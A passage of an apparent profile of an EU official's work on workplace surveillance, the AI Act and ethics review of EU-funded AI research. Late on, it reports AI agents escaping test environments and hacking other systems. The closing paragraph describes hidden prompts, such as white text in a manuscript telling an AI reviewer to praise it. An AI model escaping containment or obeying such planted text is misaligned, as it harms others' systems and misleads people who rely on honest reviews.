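Many employees, meanwhile, no longer came to the office. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, remote work had created a market for software that records what people do on their computers or photographs them through their webcams. Kritikos also linked remote work to such monitoring in *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Kritikos, 2020), where he called the monitoring "stress-inducing, demotivating and dehumanising". He returned to the subject in a Greek newspaper with *The consolidation of remote working and the fear of "invisible" surveillance* (Kritikos, 2022).

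### Moore's study for STOA

Kritikos's 2020 article on workplace monitoring introduced *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (Moore, 2020), a study that he managed and Phoebe Moore of the University of Leicester wrote. She began it in 2019, before the pandemic, after the Spanish MEP Lina Gálvez Muñoz proposed the subject. Moore compared the law in ten countries and interviewed workers in jobs ranging from dentistry to call centres. She found that content moderators and the people who train AI systems were under the closest surveillance and the most psychological strain. Kritikos later wrote a newspaper column about the hidden labour behind AI, *Η Πρωτομαγιά και οι εργάτες της TN* ("May Day and the workers of AI"; Kritikos, 2026).

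Kritikos sums up the study in four areas of concern. These match the policy options in the study's companion brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (2020).

- **Involvement at every stage.** Unions should help to decide whether the employer needs to track workers at all, then help to choose, design, assess and check the system. A union officer trained in data protection would have the same authority as the company's data protection officer.
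- **Co-determination.** Under this arrangement workers sit on management boards and share in decisions about working conditions. Eight member states, including Italy and Belgium, did not give workers this right, and Moore wanted all of them to adopt it.
- **Certification and codes of conduct.** Data protection officers should write the codes together with employers' associations, so that employers accept the rules as their own.
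- **Collective governance.** Data about one worker can train an algorithm that affects many others, so individuals should not have to decide alone what happens to it.

### The book and its 40 options

*Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* describes itself as a follow-up to Moore's study and aims to turn her four areas into detailed requirements. Emerald published it on 11 December 2023, within days of the political deal on the AI Act. Yet Kritikos's introduction still refers to the Commission's "upcoming" proposal on AI, which had appeared more than two and a half years earlier, in April 2021. His book on GMOs had also been published without an update.

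*Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (Kritikos, 2023) consists of 40 options: 14 legal, 10 on governance and 16 on ethics. Most take up only a page or two. Ron Iphofen, the series editor, writes in his introduction that they are hardly "optional", since some follow from others and some need further legislation to work.

The first option puts collective agreements ahead of individual rights. Kritikos thinks people need the right to see their data and contest automated decisions, but that few can use it alone against a complex system. He would require employers to consult unions or other representatives about the methods, purpose and duration of any new monitoring before it starts. He would also extend the rules to self-employed, temporary and platform workers. A duty to consult is weaker than co-determination, because the employer can go ahead even if the representatives object. In Germany,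 a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors staff. Kritikos wants bargaining to cover whether monitoring is necessary, but he does not say what happens if the two sides fail to agree.

He also proposes a separate EU law on workplace monitoring, backed by penalties. It would require employers to carry out a data protection impact assessment describing the planned monitoring, why it is necessary and how they will reduce the risks. The GDPR already requires such an assessment when data processing is likely to pose a high risk, but the employer first judges whether it does. A rule covering all workplace monitoring would remove that discretion.

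The book's option on consent addresses a weakness in the law that Moore had also described. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if a person gives it freely, and someone who fears for their job can hardly refuse. Employers can often avoid the problem by relying on another legal ground, such as their legitimate interests. Moore suggested that consent might mean more if workers gave it through their unions, and Kritikos also wants to redefine it for the workplace. Union consent would help only if the employer could not rely on another ground after the union refused.

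If these protections fail, one option is an ombudsman for employment affairs, to whom workers could complain without going to court. Kritikos would also consider a moratorium on certain tools, and the book's index lists emotion recognition under that option. Another option is to classify all workplace monitoring as high-risk. The Commission's proposal had already put AI that monitors or evaluates workers in that category by the time the book came out.

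The book is useful as a list of possible measures but harder to use as a plan, because Kritikos does not rank the options or say which would be enough on its own. He proposes an oversight body, an ombudsman and a high-level expert group, and a government that set up all three would still have to divide the work between them.

### A home worker and a keystroke logger

Suppose an insurance company wants to install software on the laptop of a claims handler who works from home. The software would record every keystroke and give her a daily activity score.

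Under the first option, the company would have to bring the plan to her representatives before installing anything. They might ask why it needs to record keystrokes when it can count the claims she settles. The brief on Moore's study likewise says that an employer should prevent a problem without "capturing every keystroke made by a worker" if it can. The impact assessment would also have to address what else the program might pick up, such as her passwords or a message to her doctor. Her signed consent would not be enough, because she could not safely refuse.

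If the company went ahead, a right to disconnect would protect her evenings. The score would still be a poor measure of her work, since an hour on the phone with a distressed customer produces almost no keystrokes. If a low score cost her a bonus, she could demand an explanation, challenge the decision and go to the ombudsman. A moratorium might apply if the software were also used to infer her mood from her typing. For plain keystroke logging, Kritikos only asks policymakers to "consider" its particular risks. The options would make the scheme slower and easier to contest, but they might not stop it.

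In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer could not rely on keylogger data to dismiss a web developer, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of serious misconduct when it installed the keylogger.

### The responses and the postscript

The book ends with responses by Georgios Terzis, Edward S. Dove, Patricia Leighton and an anonymous reviewer, followed by a postscript from Kritikos. Iphofen calls this transparent peer review, in which the critics could point out the work's limits and the author could adjust his proposals. To judge by the index, Terzis discussed the employee-centred approach, and the anonymous reviewer discussed why and how governments should intervene. The postscript seems to deal with the cost of compliance and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because separate systems are expensive. Cost is an obvious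 objection to a list of 40 measures, especially for small firms without lawyers or data protection staff.

### What the law requires now

Two EU laws adopted in 2024 address many of the same issues. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The Platform Work Directive is stricter but applies only to digital labour platforms, such as those for food delivery and ride-hailing. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

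| Option in the book | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before monitoring starts | Employer must inform workers and their representatives about a high-risk system | Platform must inform and consult representatives |
| Mandatory data protection impact assessment | No new duty, so the GDPR's test applies | Required for automated monitoring and decision systems |
| Rethinking consent | Not addressed | Preamble rejects workers' consent as a basis for using their data |
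| Moratorium on some tools | Ban on inferring emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban on using data about emotional state, private conversations or time off work |
| Explanation and appeal | Explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems | Explanation, and a written reply within two weeks to a request for human review |
| Ombudsman | None | None |

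The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition has applied to the claims handler's employer since February 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric data, so her employer may not use software that infers anger from how she types. The ban does not cover software that looks for anger in the wording of her emails. The duty to tell her about a high-risk system starts only in December 2027, with the other postponed rules, and the Act does not oblige her employer to negotiate. If the program only records and counts keystrokes, it may not meet the Act's definition of AI. Kritikos's option of a broad definition covering both AI and algorithmic management would cover it.

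The AI Act lets member states keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, and some have done so. Eurofound reports that since 2023 employers in Slovenia have had to consult unions and works councils before introducing video surveillance. Danish companies may use cameras at work for security and crime prevention, but not to check how efficiently people work.

The Parliament has since tried to extend protections like those for platform workers to all workers. In October 2025, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) completed a study of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. It drew on early survey data from Eurofound and the EU's workplace safety agency. Kritikos had left the Parliament by then, and three other officials managed the study. In December 2025, the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive that would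 require humans to take all decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay, give workers a right to an explanation, and ban employers from using data about workers' emotional or neurological state, their private communications or their location outside working hours.

That request shares much with the book, including its central proposal for a separate law on monitoring at work. The Platform Work Directive is a more likely model, since it already sets out most of these rules in law.

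## Ethics review of AI research at the Commission, 2021 to 2026

Kritikos moved from the Parliament to the Commission in 2021. He was still at STOA in May, when he co-wrote a workshop report, but a Commission document of 25 November lists him on the staff of the Ethics and Research Integrity Sector. The sector, part of the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, oversees the ethics review of EU-funded research, a field he knew from his earlier work on FP7 projects. His OECD profile gives his subject as AI ethics and "value alignment", which means making AI systems act according to human values, and lists him as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability.

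### From three research projects to a guidance note

In March 2021, STOA held an online workshop with SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT, three projects on the ethics of new technologies in which the EU had invested €10 million. *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* (García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues, 2021) reported that one panel considered certification schemes and self-regulation not enough to deal with algorithmic bias, although Kritikos had counted partly on certification agencies in 2018.

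The projects also wanted to change how the Commission reviewed research. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* said that researchers working on AI in EU programmes lacked ethical awareness and received too little guidance, so the EU risked funding work that damaged human rights. It asked the Commission to prepare training and guidelines for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. According to SIENNA's *Sustainability report*, the project's researchers trained Commission staff and contributed to the questions that applicants answer about AI. In CORDIS's *Placing ethics at heart of emerging technologies*, a member of the project expected that hundreds of new research projects might use its tools.

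The main result was a guidance note, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), which the Commission published in November 2021. It sets out six principles, including fairness and respect for human agency, and turns each into requirements and then into tasks for developers. Under fairness, a team must look for bias in its data and its algorithm, for example by changing a person's sex or ethnic origin in the data and checking whether the system's output changes.

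Kritikos had recommended ethics by design since 2018. He was one of five staff members who reviewed this guidance, but he did not write it. Brey had led SIENNA, and the outside reviewers included the leaders of SHERPA and PANELFIT. The Commission got a method that its own grants had funded, but reviewers with no stake in the approach might have questioned it more.

The note answers a question about trade secrets that Kritikos had left open in 2019. Under the note, companies may not use secrecy to avoid transparency if they can protect their secrets in another way, for instance by letting a trusted third party examine the system in confidence. The note is neither mandatory for applicants nor official EU guidance. It seems to have been published in a hurry, because the text still contains a reviewer's queries, including "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

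### The ethics appraisal step by step

Applicants to Horizon Europe begin with a self-assessment. They go through a table of nine groups of ethics issues, one of which is AI, and explain how they will deal with each issue that their project raises. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) gives these questions for AI:

| Question | What applicants must explain or provide if the answer is yes |
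|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will learn of the system's limits and risks, how the team will avoid bias and protect rights, and a risk assessment if relevant |
| Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | Measures against bias, discrimination and stigma |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions? | How humans will keep meaningful control, and how those affected will know that AI is involved |
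| Could its intended or plausible alternative uses harm society or the environment? | Why the project needs this technology and how the team will reduce the risks, with an algorithmic impact assessment or human rights assessment in serious or complex cases |
| Does it raise other issues, such as covert or addictive AI? | How the team will handle them, with a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |

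Applicants to the European Defence Fund answer further questions about weapons, including whether a system can distinguish threats from non-targets.

The algorithmic impact assessment in the table is one of the instruments Kritikos proposed in 2018. He probably did not put it there, because it already appears in the first version of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment*, from March 2021, when he still worked for the Parliament. That version also warned that some designs, such as systems that risk manipulating people, "could not be funded". In July, the Commission dropped those words and kept only the milder warning that such designs may be "inherently problematic".

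After the scientific evaluation, proposals on the main or reserve list go to ethics screening. Two ethics experts read each proposal, unless an earlier check has found no ethics issues. They can clear it, clear it on condition that the team accepts an independent ethics adviser or a later check, or send it to a full assessment if the issues are serious or complex. The AI examples in *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), the European Commission's training slides for the experts, include disproportionate surveillance and psychological profiling that could lead to discrimination.

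At least four external experts carry out the full assessment, according to Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026). They can set requirements for the project and ask for more information. To reject a proposal on ethical grounds, they must first refer it to a second assessment, which happens only in exceptional cases.

The team's promises become part of its obligations under the grant. During the project, the Commission can carry out an ethics check, in which its project officer works with one or more experts, or a more thorough ethics review by a panel of five. Both are mainly meant to help researchers, but the Commission can also demand corrective measures, as it explains in its *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process*.

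### An emotion-recognition project in schools

Suppose a university and a software company apply for a grant to build a system that scans pupils' faces through a classroom camera and shows the teacher who looks bored or confused. They want to test it on 600 twelve-year-olds.

They would have to answer yes to at least the first four questions in the table. They would need to explain, for instance, whether the system works equally well for children of different ethnic origins and for autistic children, whose expressions it may misread. They would also have to justify using cameras when a teacher could ask the pupils what they understood. The question about alternative uses should make them consider whether a school might use the scores to discipline pupils.

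The two screening experts would find children, systematic monitoring and psychological profiling in a single proposal, which is more than enough to justify a full assessment. The assessment panel might then require an independent adviser, an algorithmic impact assessment before anyone installs a camera, and an equally good lesson elsewhere for pupils whose parents refuse. It could also ask for an ethics check before the trial begins.

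The panel would also have to consider the law. The AI Act bans inferring emotions in schools as well as at work, so the company could not sell its product to schools in the EU. It might still sell the product abroad or adapt it for another purpose. The Commission noted in its call for proposals *Next generation AI and Human Behaviour*, published on its CORDIS database, that the ethical risks of emotion recognition vary greatly with the setting. By reviewing the classroom trial, the panel would learn little about the risks of using the software on other groups, such as shoppers.

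### What Kritikos has said about the review

In his slides from March 2023, Kritikos listed what the Commission had done to bring AI into the ethics review, including a separate section on AI in the applicants' guide and dedicated ethics checks on AI projects. He also announced four more guidance notes, covering algorithmic bias and fairness, explainable and inclusive AI, ethics audits and checks, and ethics throughout a project. The note on audits would have developed his 2018 proposal.

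Progress since then looks slow. Three years later, Fernandez-Ranada still referred applicants to the July 2021 guide, which lists the AI Act as a proposal, and included a slide on AI that read only "Coming up". By contrast, Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide for applicants to a separate European research funding network, has taken the AI Act into account since June 2025.

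While the Act was still under negotiation, Kritikos also gave a lecture in Thessaloniki. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's abstract for it, *Designing policies for responsible research and innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses the importance of a "distinct" ethics approach to AI research and the need for guidance, training and expertise. A distinct approach implies that reviewers used to medical research cannot simply apply the same methods to AI.

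His later appearances concern how to put such principles into practice. A draft meeting programme by CoARA (2025), an international coalition for reforming research assessment, lists him as keynote speaker on "operationalising ethics". He also moderated CPDP's panel *From principles to practice*, on how AI law, fundamental rights and ethics review fit together. The panel's questions included whether traditional ethics structures can cope with AI, but they are not evidence of his own views. None of these talks is a Commission decision, and a Commission official speaking in public is less free to criticise the system than Kritikos was in 2018.

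### How much the review catches

The Commission now attaches conditions to a much smaller share of projects than before. Of 14,969 projects that had gone through the ethics process by January 2025, it cleared 90.6 per cent without conditions, against 44 per cent under the previous programme, Horizon 2020. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), which reports these figures, attributes the change to a reform that concentrates effort on serious or complex cases. It does not report how many of the 1,406 projects with conditions involved AI. *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, from the European Research Council (ERC), counts 1,048 AI projects among those the ERC funded from 2007 to 2022, but that figure does not show how many the ethics experts flagged.

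A higher clearance rate is an improvement only if the experts still find the problems that matter. The Commission reports no increase in incidents, but it also concedes that it does not monitor the quality of the appraisals. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) found that experts identified about twice as many ethics issues as the applicants had. This is some reason for concern because the reformed process leaves more to the applicants, although two experts still read most of the shortlisted proposals.

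Kritikos's 2018 complaint about ethics checklists applies less to the AI questions, most of which require an explanation, but the process can still become a box-ticking exercise. According to the training slides, experts who clear a proposal outright at screening cannot add comments or recommendations, so a team that writes a fluent self-assessment may learn nothing from the review. The Commission argues that minor issues belong with universities and national ethics committees, and that most applicants should not be burdened with procedures meant for a few. This argument is reasonable for an established kind of medical study but less convincing for AI, where SHERPA had found both awareness and guidance lacking.

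The reviewers may also lack expertise, since two people may have to judge a proposal that combines machine learning, children and health data. An adviser with the right background can help later, but only if the screening experts recognise that the project needs one. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who has worked on a framework for the Commission, thinks the review should also include a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the Politecnico di Torino, he argued at a Commission panel that it should complement ethics assessment because AI can affect so many different rights. Adding it would bring the review closer to Article 27 of the AI Act.

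The hardest problem is what happens to a system after the project ends. The Commission asks applicants about plausible alternative uses and risks after deployment, but they answer before they have built anything, and the ethics checks take place only while the project is running. In the classroom example, the experts could prevent a harmful trial but could not control what the company did with the software five years later.

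### The research exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply to much of this research. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore build the emotion-recognition system without following the Act. A trial in working classrooms would be harder to fit within these exemptions, especially if a partner planned to sell the result.

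Ethics review fills part of this gap because applicants accept it in return for funding. A company that pays for its own research has not agreed to it. If that company joins a Horizon Europe project, the Commission reviews only its work on that project. A small university study may therefore receive more outside scrutiny than a large company's experiments with its most capable models.

In 2026, the scope of the AI Act's research exemption became a practical dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests outside the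 Act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The lawyers' argument seems weaker when an agent breaks into someone else's system, because the test then affects people who never agreed to take part. Still, the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Legislators were probably thinking of planned trials.

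### Secretary of the European Group on Ethics

On 1 September 2024, Kritikos became secretary of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), the first Greek to hold the post, according to ELIAMEP (2024). He kept his job as a policy analyst in the ethics sector, and HDR UK lists both roles. The EGE dates from 1991 and advises the Commission on the ethics of its laws and policies, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack chair of the European Group on Ethics*. The Commission's president appoints the group's members, who are independent of the Commission.

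Prainsack, the group's chair, describes the members and the secretariat as its two pillars. The members decide what the EGE recommends. The secretary, a Commission official, coordinates their work but is not a member. A secretary can have influence, for instance by preparing meetings and documents, but an EGE statement is no better evidence of Kritikos's views than the studies he managed at STOA.

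The EGE had shaped the ethics review before he arrived, since Dainow and Brey drew on its 2018 statement on AI and robotics for their principles. On 8 September 2026, two years into his term, the group published *Governing Neuro-AI*, about AI that uses data from the brain and nervous system. Developers can combine such data and reuse them for very different purposes. The group therefore wants governments to consider the whole infrastructure, not only individual devices and the privacy of each person's data, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). Moore's study for STOA had made a similar point about workers' data.

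### The guidelines on generative AI in research

The Commission also has guidelines for researchers in any field who use generative AI. It first published them in 2024 and revises them as the technology changes. *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, the third version, dates from May 2026. The unit responsible for this version deals with AI in science and is separate from the ethics sector, so Kritikos's post is not a reason to credit him with the guidelines.

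The latest changes to the Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research are small. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, researchers should verify the sources, factual claims and summaries that an AI system gives them, and should be open about using AI when they work with third parties. European Office of Cyprus' *Updated ERA living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI* adds that organisations should watch for "hidden prompts", instructions to an AI system that people cannot see. For example, an author could hide white text in a manuscript telling an AI reviewer to praise it. The same trick could work in a grant proposal if an ethics expert asked a chatbot to summarise it.
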